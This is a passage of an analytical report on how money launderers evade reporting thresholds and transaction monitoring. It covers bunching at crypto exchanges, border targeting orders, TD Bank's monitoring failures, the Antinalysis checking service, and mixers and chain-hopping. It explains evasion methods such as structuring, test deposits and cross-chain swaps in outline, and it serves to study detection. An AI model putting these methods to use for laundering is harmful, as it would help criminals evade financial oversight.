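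To measure bunching, Nershi first sorted the trades around the threshold into bins 10 dollars or euros wide. A trade of $994, for example, belongs in the bin from $990 to $1,000. The next step was to fit a smooth curve to the number of trades in each bin, leaving out the 100 dollars or euros just below the threshold, where bunching would distort it. The curve then gives an expected number of trades for each of the bins left out. If Cⱼ is the actual number of trades in bin j and Ĉⱼ is the expected number, the excess is

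B = the sum of (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ) over the bins just below the threshold,

and the bunching estimate is

b = B / (the average of Ĉⱼ over the same bins).

People like round numbers, so transactions could bunch near a threshold for reasons unrelated to screening. To check for this, Nershi repeated the calculation at 500 and 1,500, where no rule applied. For exchanges in Japan, the threshold was 100,000 yen and the comparison points were 50,000 and 150,000 yen. The statistically significant results were as follows.

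| Screening rule | Trades | Just below the threshold, or 1,000 where none applied | Just below the comparison points |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 dollars or euros | Bitcoin and Ethereum | Excess | None |
| From 100,000 yen | Bitcoin | Excess | None |
| From 100,000 yen | Ethereum | None | Excess at both |
| No screening | Bitcoin and Ethereum | None | Excess below $500 in dollar trades |
| Every customer | Bitcoin | None | Excess below $500 |
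| Every customer | Ethereum | Fewer trades than expected | None |

The pattern fits avoidance of screening, except in Ethereum trades for yen. The excesses below $500 show that the method can also find bunching where there is no rule to avoid. Nershi attributes these excesses to a larger share of small trades on those exchanges. Customers rounding up to $1,000 explains the shortage of Ethereum trades below that amount on exchanges that screened everyone.

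People also often trade round amounts of cryptocurrency. When Bitcoin costs $9,500, as it did for part of July 2020, someone who sells a tenth of a coin makes a $950 trade without thinking about any threshold. Nershi argues that prices varied too much between exchanges, and from minute to minute, for this to explain the results. The comparison between countries is a stronger argument, because customers everywhere could sell a tenth of a coin, but the excess of trades below 1,000 appeared only where that threshold mattered.

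### How large the excess was

Coinmetro, an exchange in Estonia, had a bunching estimate of 58.8 for Bitcoin trades in euros, which Nershi interprets as nearly 59 times more trades below the threshold than expected. Binance US, which had to screen everyone, had an estimate of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

Coinmetro's excess is enormous, but it is about a tenth of what Nershi's wording suggests. The formula divides the total excess in all the bins below the threshold by the expected number of trades in a single average bin. If the curve predicts 100 trades in each of ten bins, or 1,000 altogether, an estimate of 58.8 means 5,880 extra trades, which is 5.9 times the expected total.

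The correction matters more for the main results. Nershi reports two to three times more trades than expected for most currencies, and eight times more for Bitcoin trades in yen. If these figures rest on the same reading of the formula, the real excesses are about 20 to 30% for most currencies and 80% for Bitcoin in yen. In that case, most trades just below the threshold would have happened even without it.

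Over the two months, the excess still came to between $8.6 million and $246.8 million in Bitcoin trades, depending on the currency, and between $3.2 million and $35.4 million in Ethereum trades.

None of this can show that any particular trade was criminal. The records give the time, size and price of each trade but don't identify the customer, so they can't show whether one person made 20 trades of $990 or 20 people made one each. Nershi points out that screening was free and customers had to do it only once, so inconvenience alone gave them little reason to avoid it. But honest customers may still dislike handing identity documents to an exchange.

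Because the bunching persisted, Nershi also concludes that exchanges failed to act on an obvious warning sign. FATF guidance lists as high-risk any transactions that customers size to avoid reporting, and an exchange could respond by lowering its own threshold. The evidence for Nershi's conclusion is weaker, because the bunching could also persist if exchanges confidentially reported these customers to the authorities. The customers would not know about the reports and might carry on as before.

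### Before and after a new rule

The British Virgin Islands introduced a $1,000 screening threshold during the study. On July 10, 2020, its regulator told cryptocurrency businesses to comply with anti-laundering rules, including screening. Nershi compared trading there before and after that date with trading on exchanges that remained unregulated. The calculation, known as difference-in-differences, is

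effect = (change on British Virgin Islands exchanges) − (change on unregulated exchanges).

Subtracting the change on unregulated exchanges removes anything that affected both groups, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin. Nershi measured the share of daily trades in each $10 bin, counting only trades within $250 of the threshold. That range contains 50 bins, so an average bin holds 2% of the trades. After the rule, the share of Bitcoin trades in the bin just below $1,000 rose by 7.6 percentage points more on regulated exchanges than on unregulated ones. For Ethereum, the difference was 3.4 points. Across the nearest five bins, the differences were 1.8 points for Bitcoin and 1.1 for Ethereum. The share below $500 or $1,500 did not change significantly.

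These changes are large and occur where the rule would predict them, but the comparison is fragile, and Nershi does not treat it as definitive. Data collection began only nine days before the rule, too short a period to establish that the two groups had been following similar trends. Only two exchanges came under the new rule, and nobody outside them knows when they began screening. Bitcoin trades on those exchanges were already bunching below $1,000 before July 10. Nershi suggests that customers may have anticipated the rule, but the earlier bunching could equally have had some other cause that continued afterwards. The Ethereum result is more convincing because there was no significant bunching beforehand.

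Nershi proposes screening customers at random, with a probability that depends on the size of the transaction. Suppose an exchange screens 10% of $1,000 trades, 5% of $500 trades and 1% of $100 trades. A customer who moves $10,000 in ten trades of $1,000 has a 65% chance of at least one check. With 20 trades of $500 the chance is 64%, and with 100 trades of $100 it is 63%. Splitting the money into smaller trades barely lowers the chance of a check, even if the exchange publishes the probabilities.

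### When cash businesses closed

Launderers can also avoid structuring by mixing criminal cash with the takings of a restaurant, concert venue or other business that handles a lot of cash, which gives the business a plausible reason for large deposits. Many such businesses closed in spring 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and Ruehsen and Murphy expected launderers to turn to structuring instead. This would be displacement, in which illicit activity moves to another channel when one is watched or closed.

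Banks began filing more structuring-related suspicious activity reports (SARs) in April 2020. Two statistical methods for finding lasting changes in the average, applied to monthly SAR counts from 2014 to mid-2023, placed the shift to a higher average around the middle of 2020. From 2021 through 2023, banks filed 53% more of these reports per year than in 2014 through 2019. Reports from money services businesses also rose in 2020, but peaked in 2021 and then fell back to their 2020 level. Casinos, which also take in large amounts of cash, filed 29% more SARs of all kinds.

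The timing fits displacement, but SARs cover only what institutions notice and choose to report. Ruehsen and Murphy accept that banks may have searched harder for structuring, but doubt that this could explain a 53% rise. Inflation may also have pushed more legitimate deposits towards $10,000. In addition, reports from banks did not fall back once most businesses had reopened. Ruehsen and Murphy respond that some businesses closed permanently and others began taking more electronic payments, which left less legitimate cash to mix with illicit cash. The study has no comparison group in which cash businesses stayed open, so it cannot separate these explanations.

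If Ruehsen and Murphy are right, the closures pushed launderers into a channel that banks watch closely, so reports would have increased even if laundering had not.

### Lower thresholds near the Mexican border

In 1988, Congress let the Treasury lower the reporting threshold in specific areas because launderers were keeping their transactions below $10,000. The Treasury does this through geographic targeting orders, which require businesses in an area to report smaller transactions for up to 180 days and can be renewed. The law makes these orders confidential unless the Treasury decides otherwise. In 1989, the Treasury explained that once offenders learned where an order applied, "criminals merely will move on to another non-targeted branch", according to *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), a Ninth Circuit appeals ruling on a recent order.

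In March 2025, FinCEN publicly ordered money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California to file a currency transaction report (CTR) for cash transactions of more than $200. FinCEN chose $200 to cover nearly all the transactions that drug cartels might use for structuring, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Because FinCEN's order would also cover nearly all legitimate transactions, as the government conceded, the fact that a CTR was filed would provide almost no information about whom to suspect.

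The number of reports rose sharply. One business filed about 1,600 in a month, compared with 123 in all of 2024, according to the U.S. District Court in El Paso (2025). Another Texas business expected its monthly reports to rise from ten to 3,288. At the May 2025 hearing in the San Antonio case, the government could not say whether FinCEN had the capacity to act on the new reports or whether they had produced usable information about the cartels.

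In principle, a lower threshold makes structuring harder. Moving $1 million without a CTR takes at least 100 transactions under the $10,000 rule and at least 5,000 under a $200 rule. But launderers need these extra transactions only if they keep using the businesses that the order covers. Banks next door to some of those businesses still had a $10,000 threshold, and so did money services businesses in neighbouring ZIP codes. The Texas court criticised FinCEN for not considering how cartels might respond.

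People may avoid a reporting threshold even when they have no criminal money, which is one reason to be careful with Nershi's results. Novedades y Servicios, a small San Diego business that had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, had to comply with the new rule for about a week. Its owner reported losing 50 to 60% of the in-store customers to whom she explained it. Some feared that the government would put them on a list of criminals. Others planned to go to businesses outside the covered ZIP codes, one of which was a five-minute drive away. Another San Diego business reported a similar loss. Both businesses had an interest in showing harm, and their accounts don't show what any launderer did.

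Keeping the order secret would probably not have prevented this for long. A covered business has to verify the customer's identity before completing the transaction, so a customer who must give a Social Security number to send $300 learns that something has changed.

The courts have since made broad secret orders harder to issue. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction that blocked the order in part of California. It found that an order covering every money services business in an area was probably a regulation, which FinCEN could not issue without first inviting public comment. Because inviting comment would reveal the order, confidential orders may be practical only against particular businesses, such as a money remitter that received one in 1991 after an informant uncovered evidence of wrongdoing.

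FinCEN had already raised the border threshold to $1,000 in September 2025, saying it wanted to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses. The latest version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027 and covers parts of Texas and New Mexico. In the order, FinCEN encourages businesses to file SARs about customers who try to evade the $1,000 threshold, so it evidently expects structuring below that amount too. The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents Novedades, pointed out that the order leaves out the areas of California and Arizona that earlier versions covered. The group's challenge on behalf of Texas businesses was still before another appeals court in September.

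### Proposals to raise the national threshold

Outside the border areas, the threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, but lawmakers were pressing to raise it. A House bill would have raised it to $30,000 as introduced (CU Times, 2025), and a committee sent an amended version to the full House in March 2026. A Senate bill would also raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025). In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee (2026) published a letter in which lawmakers told FinCEN they were "deeply disappointed" that its proposed reform of anti-laundering programmes left the thresholds unchanged. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, said in July that senior Treasury officials might still act (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026).

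A higher threshold would spare banks and their customers many reports that nobody reads, but investigators would lose some that they use. The median amounts on CTRs in the IRS's criminal investigations were between $12,000 and $12,543, so banks would not have filed at least half of those reports under a $30,000 threshold. Structuring would also become easier, because a launderer could move $1 million in 34 transactions instead of 100.

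Raising the threshold to $30,000 would also allow a better test of bunching than any so far. If people size their deposits to avoid CTRs, the excess below $10,000 should shrink and a new one should appear below $30,000. Banks could measure both shifts in their own records, using years of data from before the change instead of nine days.

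## Court and investigation records of launderers testing detectors

Bunching shows that many people keep their transactions below a threshold, but not how any of them learned where it was. Court papers, company statements and blockchain tracers' reports sometimes show how, because they follow particular people. They describe a depositor who changed course when a bank teller reacted, thieves who may have sent small sums ahead of large ones, a website that sold previews of what an exchange's software would flag, and launderers who settled on a bank that stopped very little.

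### A depositor who reacted to the teller

In 2007 the owner of a limousine business on the US East Coast handed a bank teller two $10,000 stacks of cash to deposit into his personal and business accounts. When the teller began preparing a currency transaction report (CTR), the owner took $100 off each stack. He eventually deposited only $9,900, according to FinCEN's *Judge Rules Defendant Guilty of Structuring; No Connection to Criminal Activity Alleged*.

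He learned within seconds that he had crossed a reporting threshold, but he seems to have misjudged where it was. One stack alone would not have required a report, but the two together did, because the rule counts the day's total cash. If he had deposited both reduced stacks, the total would have been $19,800, and the bank would still have had to file.

He probably already knew something about the rule. Over five months he made or arranged about 15 cash deposits totaling some $140,000, all but two of them between $9,000 and $9,900. FinCEN does not say when in those months he met the teller, so the teller may have taught him the limit or only reminded him of it.

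In 2009 a federal judge convicted him of one count of structuring, for the two stacks, and acquitted him of another. Prosecutors had to show that he knew about the reporting rule and broke up his cash to evade it, and what he did at the counter was strong evidence of both. They did not charge him with laundering, because they had no indication that the money came from crime. However, his assistant told investigators that he often gave her cash from his closed office to deposit, and that the business didn't generate that much money.

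Anyone can look up the $10,000 reporting rule without leaving a trace, but the limousine owner tried to avoid it in front of a bank employee who was already filling in the form.

### Small deposits after the 2019 Binance theft

Launderers can't look up how a cryptocurrency exchange screens deposits. In May 2019 hackers stole 7,000 bitcoins from Binance, the world's largest exchange. Four other exchanges, Coinbase, Poloniex, Kraken and Huobi, blacklisted the coins and would freeze any that arrived directly from the thieves. The thieves therefore passed the coins through a long chain of transactions, but they could not know how long it had to be before an exchange stopped recognising the coins.

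Grant Blaisdell, co-founder of the tracing firm Coinfirm, reported that coins stolen from Binance had reached six services, "likely to test whether they would be detected and frozen". CryptoSlate's *Hackers continue laundering 7,000 Bitcoin from the Binance hack* lists the amounts. The dollar values below use a price of about $11,760 per coin, inferred from the article.

| Service | Bitcoins received | Approximate value |
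|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 5.9851 | $70,000 |
| Luno | 0.2987 | $3,500 |
| Huobi | 0.1259 | $1,500 |
| BTC-Alpha | 0.0439 | $520 |
| CoinGate | 0.0089 | $100 |
| BitPay | 0.0009 | $10 |

If the six deposits were tests, they were cheap, totaling about $76,000, or less than 0.1% of what the hackers had stolen. If every service had frozen the money it received, the hackers would have lost only that amount and learned that their chain of transactions was still too short.

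But Coinfirm could see only the amounts and where they went, and had to infer the motive. Kraken received 93% of the total, and $70,000 is a lot to risk on a test when $10 might be enough. BitPay and CoinGate process payments for shops, so the two smallest transfers could have been purchases. Some of the coins may also have changed hands along the way, in which case the depositors were not the hackers. Coinfirm sells screening services to exchanges, so it had a commercial interest in presenting the thieves as afraid of screening.

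CryptoSlate asked the recipients about the deposits but had received no replies when it published, so it is unclear whether any of them froze the money. CryptoSlate also names the mixer ChipMixer as the largest recipient of the stolen coins, with at least 6.4634 bitcoins. That figure equals the sum of the six deposits in the table, so it is probably a mistake.

Even if an exchange had accepted a deposit, the hackers could not have been sure the route was safe. The exchange might credit $100 without much scrutiny but hold $1 million that arrived by the same route, or it might freeze the account months later.

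### Antinalysis, a preview of the exchange's check

In August 2021 a service called Antinalysis offered launderers a way to test their coins without risking money and an account on a test deposit. Customers reached it through Tor, software that hides who is visiting a website, and submitted a bitcoin address to get an estimate of where its coins had come from. The tool rated coins from ransomware, theft and darknet markets (hidden websites that sell illegal goods) as "extreme risk", and newly mined coins or coins from regulated exchanges as "no risk", according to Forkast's *Shutdown of dark web tool Antinalysis suggests harder times ahead*.

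Each check cost about $3, with a minimum purchase of $30, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The largest plan offered 5,000 checks for $6,000, or $1.20 each. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed 9,000 attempts in the easiest setting. At $1.20 each, that many checks would cost about $10,800, and no exchange would see them.

CoinDesk's *Alleged Dark Web Blockchain Analytics Tool Antinalysis Suspended* (2021) quotes a blog post about the service by Tom Robinson, co-founder of the tracing company Elliptic. Robinson wrote that launderers could now "test their own laundering methods" before risking a deposit at an exchange. In their advert, the sellers likewise promised a view "from the opponent's point of view". They warned that bitcoin moved through the privacy-focused cryptocurrency Monero and back, a well-known detour, would still get a high-risk label.

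#### Whose data it used, and how good they were

Nick Bax, an independent tracing expert, ran the sample address from the Antinalysis advert through AMLBot, an existing service, and got almost the same percentages. He guessed that Antinalysis was reselling AMLBot's cheapest product under a new name. Elliptic confirmed that the two services gave identical results, and added that AMLBot was itself a reseller for Crystal Blockchain, an analytics company. The launderers were therefore buying, through two resellers, data that a tracing company had gathered to catch launderers.

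AMLBot also had ordinary customers, including Bax and merchants who wanted to avoid accepting stolen coins. But according to Silicon UK, Elliptic found that it was first advertised on Russian-language hacking sites in 2019, so criminals may have had access to such checks two years before Antinalysis appeared.

Elliptic tried a range of addresses on Antinalysis and judged it "poor at detecting links to major darknet markets and other criminal entities", as quoted in The Block's *Cybercriminals are turning blockchain analytics to their advantage*. Elliptic competes with Crystal, so its verdict calls for some caution. If it was right, a launderer whose coins came back as "no risk" might deposit them at an exchange with better software and lose them. Antinalysis would have been more reliable for predicting the results at an exchange that also relied on Crystal's data, but a customer usually can't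 find out which company's software an exchange uses.

#### Closure and return

AMLBot cut off Antinalysis within eight hours of its exposure. An administrator who signed as "Pharoh" complained to the BBC reporter Joe Tidy and said the tool was not just for criminals.

AMLBot then sent British police all the addresses that people had checked through Antinalysis, according to Forkast's *Dark web tool Antinalysis is back and openly available on the internet*. Some of these addresses had no previous link to crime, but AMLBot assumed that criminals had used them, added them to its tracking database and passed them to other large companies in the market. A launderer who paid $3 to check an address might therefore have caused it to be flagged.

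AMLBot's assumption was too sweeping, because anyone could check any address, including someone else's. Elliptic had submitted addresses itself to evaluate the tool, and a careful bitcoin buyer might check a seller's address before paying. A list of checked addresses could give investigators useful leads, but an exchange that treated every address on it as criminal would have frozen some innocent people's money.

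The company also re-examined its existing customers and began looking for request patterns similar to those from Antinalysis, which could reveal people who were testing detectors.

Within a week Antinalysis was back, now on the open web as well as through Tor, and it took payment only in Monero. The operators announced that they no longer depended on anyone else to label addresses. They collected data from other websites and databases, and traced at most 1,000 transactions and five steps back from an address, which Forkast considered shallower than commercial tools. Working without a supplier meant that AMLBot could not hand over their customers' addresses again, but it probably made the checks worse.

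Benjamin Sauter, a cryptocurrency lawyer, expected more tools of this kind and thought many would be sold openly. They are hard to suppress because they have legitimate uses. A thief can use one to find out whether a shop will refuse stolen coins, but the shop needs the same information to refuse them.

#### The operator

Robinson traced Antinalysis to a developer of Incognito Market, a darknet market for drugs. The market's leader, Rui-Siang Lin, received a 30-year prison sentence in February 2026 after pleading guilty to drug conspiracy, money laundering and conspiring to sell mislabelled medication. The market sold more than $105 million of drugs, according to the Justice Department's *“Incognito Market” Owner Sentenced To 30 Years*.

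Lin helped found the market in October 2020, ten months before Antinalysis appeared. When he pleaded guilty in December 2024, the Justice Department gave his aliases as "Pharoah" and "faro", and the first differs by one letter from the signature on the message to the BBC. The similarity strongly suggests that he was the administrator, but he was sentenced for running the market, and the announcement of his sentence does not mention the checking service.

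Investigators identified Lin partly by the kind of tracing that Antinalysis claimed to help people avoid. Forkast reported that they followed at least four transactions to his cryptocurrency wallet, and from there found an exchange account in his own name. If Lin did run the service, investigators identified him despite his access to its address checks.

When he closed the market in March 2024, he stole at least $1 million that users had on deposit and threatened to publish their histories and cryptocurrency addresses unless they paid him. Anyone who buys an address check from a criminal runs a similar risk, because the seller learns which addresses worry the buyer.

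### TD Bank, where launderers had little to learn

Launderers who find an institution that lets nearly everything through don't need to find a detector's boundary precisely. TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, was such an institution for years. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Penalties from other agencies brought the total to about $3 billion.

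As part of the plea, the bank accepted the Justice Department's *Statement Of Facts*, an unusually detailed account of what had gone wrong. It describes several laundering networks, the largest of which belonged to Da Ying Sze, whom the bank's employees knew as David.

Sze had tried to launder money through many financial institutions, and he told investigators that TD's policies and procedures were by far the most permissive. He therefore took most of his business there. Of the $653 million he admitted laundering, about $474 million passed through TD between January 2018 and February 2021.

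#### Cash over the counter

Sze made little effort to hide. On July 21, 2020, he made a $372,000 cash transaction at a branch in midtown Manhattan while the account's official owner sat in the background. He made another the same day, for $290,000, at a different branch. On some days he deposited more than $1 million.

These sums were far above $10,000, so the bank filed the required CTRs. But 564 of them, covering about $413 million, named the account owners, who were fronting for Sze, and failed to identify him as the person who brought in the cash. Structuring would have avoided the reports but required thousands of smaller deposits. Sze could let the bank file the reports because they pointed investigators to other people.

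Bribery explains only part of this. The bank's form filled in the account holder's details automatically, and dozens of employees in many branches did not change them.

#### The rules that were not running

Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD's automated monitoring skipped 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or about $18.3 trillion. The bank added no new monitoring rules from at least 2014 until late 2022, and removed at least nine.

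In about 2011, the bank had switched off several rules that flagged large cash transactions by businesses. It meant to adjust them and turn them back on, but they stayed off for 11 years. The Justice Department estimates that one of these rules would have raised 271 alerts on business accounts that Sze's network controlled. The same rule would have raised another 161 on the main account of a separate network, which posed as a jewellery and precious metals business and deposited more than $122 million in cash. With the rule off, that account never produced an automated alert.

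The bank did run other rules, but they could catch almost nothing. In 2020 it began screening payments through Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, with two rules written for wire transfers. They flagged personal customers who deposited more than $10,000 or transferred more than $9,000 within five days. But Zelle customers could move no more than $10,000 in any 30 days, so a launderer who split payments over a week or two would not have triggered an alert.

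The Statement of Facts gives no sign that Sze or anyone else outside the bank knew which rules were off. They didn't need to know, because each large deposit that went through without trouble gave them a reason to make the next one.

#### What the staff noticed

Human reviewers did better than the software, but the bank failed to act on much of what they noticed. Branch employees reported Sze's network internally several times, and one wrote that the group was possibly laundering money. The team that handled these reports was understaffed, and in August 2020 a manager allowed it to tell branches to stop reporting certain repeat customers, including Sze's network, unless their activity changed or continued beyond 60 days. Several employees concluded that the bank was comfortable with what Sze was doing.

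The bank eventually filed suspicious activity reports on the network, but they covered only about 70% of the suspicious activity and left out Sze himself. From 2018 through 2021, the bank took nearly four months on average to close an account after deciding to do so. Sze's network and a second one, which sent money to Colombia, moved another $168 million through accounts the bank had already decided to close.

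#### What bribes bought

Sze gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards and explained that he wanted them to keep processing his transactions. That was about 12 cents for every $1,000 he moved through the bank. Wilfredo Aquino, an assistant branch manager, accepted more than $11,000 of the cards and processed about 1,680 official bank checks for the network, worth over $92 million. Aquino knew Sze was bringing in the cash but never named him on a CTR. He also knew the bank had closed other accounts linked to Sze for suspicious activity, so he could see which accounts had attracted attention. In July 2026 a court sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Two TD Bank Insiders Sentenced for Facilitating Money Laundering, Fraud*.

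Five TD employees took bribes to help launderers move money to Colombia. The launderers put funds into accounts in the United States and withdrew them as cash in Colombia, in amounts that averaged about $200. The employees opened the accounts, often with no account holder present, for bribes of between $50 and $2,500 per account. TD allowed 15 debit cards per business account, but the employees sometimes issued more than 50. When the bank closed an account, they helped open another.

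Leonardo Ayala, a retail banker in Florida, unblocked debit cards that TD had restricted as suspicious, according to the Justice Department's *TD Bank Insider Sentenced to Prison for Accepting Bribes*. A failed attempt normally leaves a launderer with a frozen card or a lost account. With Ayala's help, the network could see what the bank flagged and keep using the card.

#### Where the customers came from

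In 2019, analysts at TD described the Colombian withdrawals to the bank's senior anti-laundering staff. That September, several managers acknowledged that stricter safeguards at competing banks were driving launderers to TD. The bank considered new controls but dropped them, partly because they might annoy customers. Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

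This looks like displacement, and the people who described it could see some of the customers arriving. But they did not measure how much of the increase came from other banks, and some of the withdrawals may have been legitimate. TD also charged lower fees than its competitors for withdrawals abroad. One Colombian network made about 70% of its withdrawals through TD accounts, and the fees, spare debit cards and weak identity checks all gave it reasons to use TD.

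### Who gets into the records, and what they intended

People who test a detector successfully rarely appear in court. As an invented example, suppose 100 launderers test banks' detectors carelessly and half get caught, while another 100 test them carefully and 5% get caught. Prosecutors would have files on 50 careless launderers and five careful ones. Someone who read only those files would conclude that about 91% of testers were careless, when only half were.

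The records are also skewed towards methods that leave evidence. The limousine owner dealt with a teller in person, and the coins from Binance moved on a public ledger. Police received the addresses from Antinalysis only because its supplier was a company willing to hand them over. Launderers may leave no record if they learn a bank's habits from an associate, or if they test a bank and give up because they find it too risky.

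This problem is smaller in the TD case because prosecutors obtained the bank's internal messages and reports, which describe years of laundering that the bank failed to stop. Even so, the bank did not discover its corrupt employees in the Colombian scheme until police arrested one of them in October 2023. A similar scheme at a bank that police never investigated would not appear in these records.

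Intent is harder to establish than conduct. Sze explained why he chose TD, but he was a convicted launderer talking about a bank that prosecutors were pursuing, and may have had reasons to stress its faults. The volume of cash he took there supports his account. Coinfirm had no such statement from the Binance thieves, only a set of small transfers. Many honest users also send a few dollars first to check that the money arrives, because nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment to a mistyped address.

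## What blockchain tracing shows about mixers and chain-hopping

A blockchain lists every payment with its time, its amount and the addresses at both ends, so unlike court files, it also covers launderers who were not caught. This lets researchers see where stolen money goes after a mixer closes, without waiting for a trial.

The ledger doesn't contain names, so tracers need a starting point. A theft provides a good one, because once an exchange announces which of its addresses the thieves emptied, anyone can follow the money from there. Tracers can also use the thieves' habits. North Korean hackers have a recognisable way of funding their wallets, making test transactions and laundering what they steal, according to White's *It's always North Korea* (2026). They also sometimes reuse wallets. The tracing company Elliptic linked a wallet that received money from the October 2026 Binance theft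 to an earlier theft from another exchange, Bitget.

But if tracers recognise a group partly by how it launders money, they are most likely to miss its thefts when it launders the proceeds differently. Blockchain data can therefore understate how much launderers change their methods.

### How a mixer hides a payment

Suppose 100 people each put one coin into a mixer, and each later withdraws one coin to a new address. An observer sees 100 identical deposits and 100 identical withdrawals, and has a 1% chance of correctly guessing which deposit funded a particular withdrawal.

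Timing can improve the guess. If only 20 people had made their deposits by the time of the withdrawal, the chance of guessing correctly rises to 5%. If four of those deposits came in the past day, and half of all users withdraw within a day, each of the four has about a 12.5% chance of being the right one. Amounts can help even more. If the mixer accepts any sum, and one person deposits 37.4 coins shortly before someone withdraws 37.4, the observer can be almost certain that the two transactions are linked.

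Large sums are hard to hide in a mixer even when every deposit is the same size, because the cover comes from other users' deposits. A thief with 60 coins has to make 60 one-coin deposits. If other users make only 40, an observer who picks a withdrawal at random has a 60% chance of finding the thief's money.

Tracers have followed money through mixers. In June 2022 hackers stole $100 million from the blockchain company Harmony and sent it through the mixer Tornado Cash. The money lay dormant for months. When it began moving towards exchanges through complex chains of transactions, the tracing firm Elliptic recognised it and alerted them, according to The Record's *Binance, Huobi freeze some cryptocurrency stolen in $100 million Harmony hack*. The exchanges froze $1.4 million of the $100 million. Elliptic had an interest in advertising this success, but the small sum shows that a successful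 trace may recover little of what was stolen.

Even without undoing the mixing, an exchange can treat the use of a mixer as suspicious and hold any coins that come from one. That rule also catches honest people who want privacy, such as someone who doesn't want an employer to see every payment they make from the address that receives their salary. It also gives launderers a reason to look for a route that is more common among honest people.

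### How chain-hopping hides a payment

Investors exchange one cryptocurrency for another all the time, so swapping attracts less suspicion than using a mixer. Suppose a launderer sends $50,000 of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to a swap service. The service keeps the ether and pays out slightly less than $50,000 of bitcoin to a new address on the Bitcoin blockchain. Ethereum's ledger shows the first payment and Bitcoin's shows the second, but neither shows that the two are connected.

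An observer can try to trace a swap into bitcoin by looking for a bitcoin payment of about the right value within a few minutes of the swap. If 200 swaps took place in that time but only two were of similar size, the observer has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. After three such swaps, the chance of having chosen correctly every time is 12.5%.

Tracers can do much better when a service publishes records that connect the two payments. THORChain, a swap network run by many independent computers, publishes such records. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. Within two weeks, they had converted most of the stolen ether to bitcoin, largely through THORChain. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported in early March that investigators could still trace about 77% of the money. They had lost track of another 20%, and about 3% was frozen. By late April, after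 the thieves had put some of the bitcoin through mixers, investigators had lost track of close to 28%.

The swaps through THORChain slowed tracing more than they prevented it. But a delay can be enough for launderers to keep the money, because an exchange can freeze a deposit only before it is withdrawn.

### How launderers responded when governments closed mixers

Early mixers were businesses that took customers' coins and later paid out different ones. These are called custodial mixers because the operator holds the money. Customers had to trust the operator not to steal it or keep records.

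Police could close such a business by taking its servers. Dutch investigators shut down one called Bestmixer in May 2019. In March 2023 German and American authorities seized ChipMixer, along with about seven terabytes of data and bitcoin worth some €44 million, according to Europol. Data from a seizure like this can expose people who used the mixer years earlier.

Tornado Cash, which appeared in 2019, consists of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that anyone can use, so no operator holds the coins. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, and keeps a secret code. To withdraw, the user proves mathematically that they know the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one. Authorities had no server to seize, and the developers had given up the power to change the central programs.

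The US Treasury responded in August 2022 by sanctioning Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said more than $7 billion had been laundered there since 2019, but that was roughly the total value of all deposits, including those from honest users. Elliptic could link only about $1.5 billion to crime. The true figure is probably between the two, because tracers identify only some of the criminals.

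#### Use during the sanctions

Deposits to Tornado Cash fell by 68% in the 30 days after the sanctions, according to the tracing company Chainalysis. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found a lasting drop in the mixer's transactions and in the diversity of its users.

The researchers also examined the people who assemble Ethereum's transactions into blocks, the batches added to its ledger. Some refused to include Tornado Cash transactions, but others kept including them. Partial refusal does little to stop a payment. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if 70% of blocks exclude Tornado Cash, a user waits an average of 40 seconds. If 99% exclude it, the average wait is 20 minutes. To survive, the mixer therefore needed only a small number of participants to keep including its transactions.

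Deposits later recovered while the sanctions were still in force. Users deposited nearly $2 billion in the first half of 2024, more than in all of 2023, according to the analytics company Flipside Crypto. Part of the increase reflects a higher ether price. The rest could be consistent with the New York Fed study if fewer people were depositing larger amounts, in which case each user would have had fewer others to hide among.

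#### Where the hackers went

North Korean hackers' choice of mixers suggests why money returned to Tornado Cash. In May 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Blender, a custodial mixer they used. A mixer called Sinbad opened that autumn, and Elliptic concluded that it was probably Blender under a new name. The hackers moved to Sinbad, which authorities seized in November 2023. In March 2024 Elliptic saw money it attributed to the same hackers going into Tornado Cash again. With Sinbad gone, few other mixers were large enough for their needs.

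The hackers had therefore returned to a service that was still under sanctions. Sanctions work by making people afraid of breaking American law, and North Korean hackers, who already live under sanctions, have less to lose by breaking it than honest users do. The sanctions on the service may have driven away a larger share of its honest users than of the criminals they were aimed at.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash, because programs that nobody can own or change are not property. The Treasury removed the sanctions in March 2025. The effect is hard to isolate because deposits had already recovered a year earlier. Criminals still use the mixer. The Binance attacker funded the preparations with small withdrawals from it, according to Donnelly's *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026).

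Closing mixers does seem to have reduced their use. Chainalysis found that criminal addresses sent mixers about $504 million in 2023, down from $1 billion in 2022. Over the same period, the amount those addresses sent to bridges, services that move value between blockchains, rose from $312 million to $744 million. The increase for bridges was nearly as large as the drop for mixers, which is consistent with criminals moving from mixers to chain-hopping, but the totals don't show whether the same people switched.

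### How fast cross-chain crime has grown

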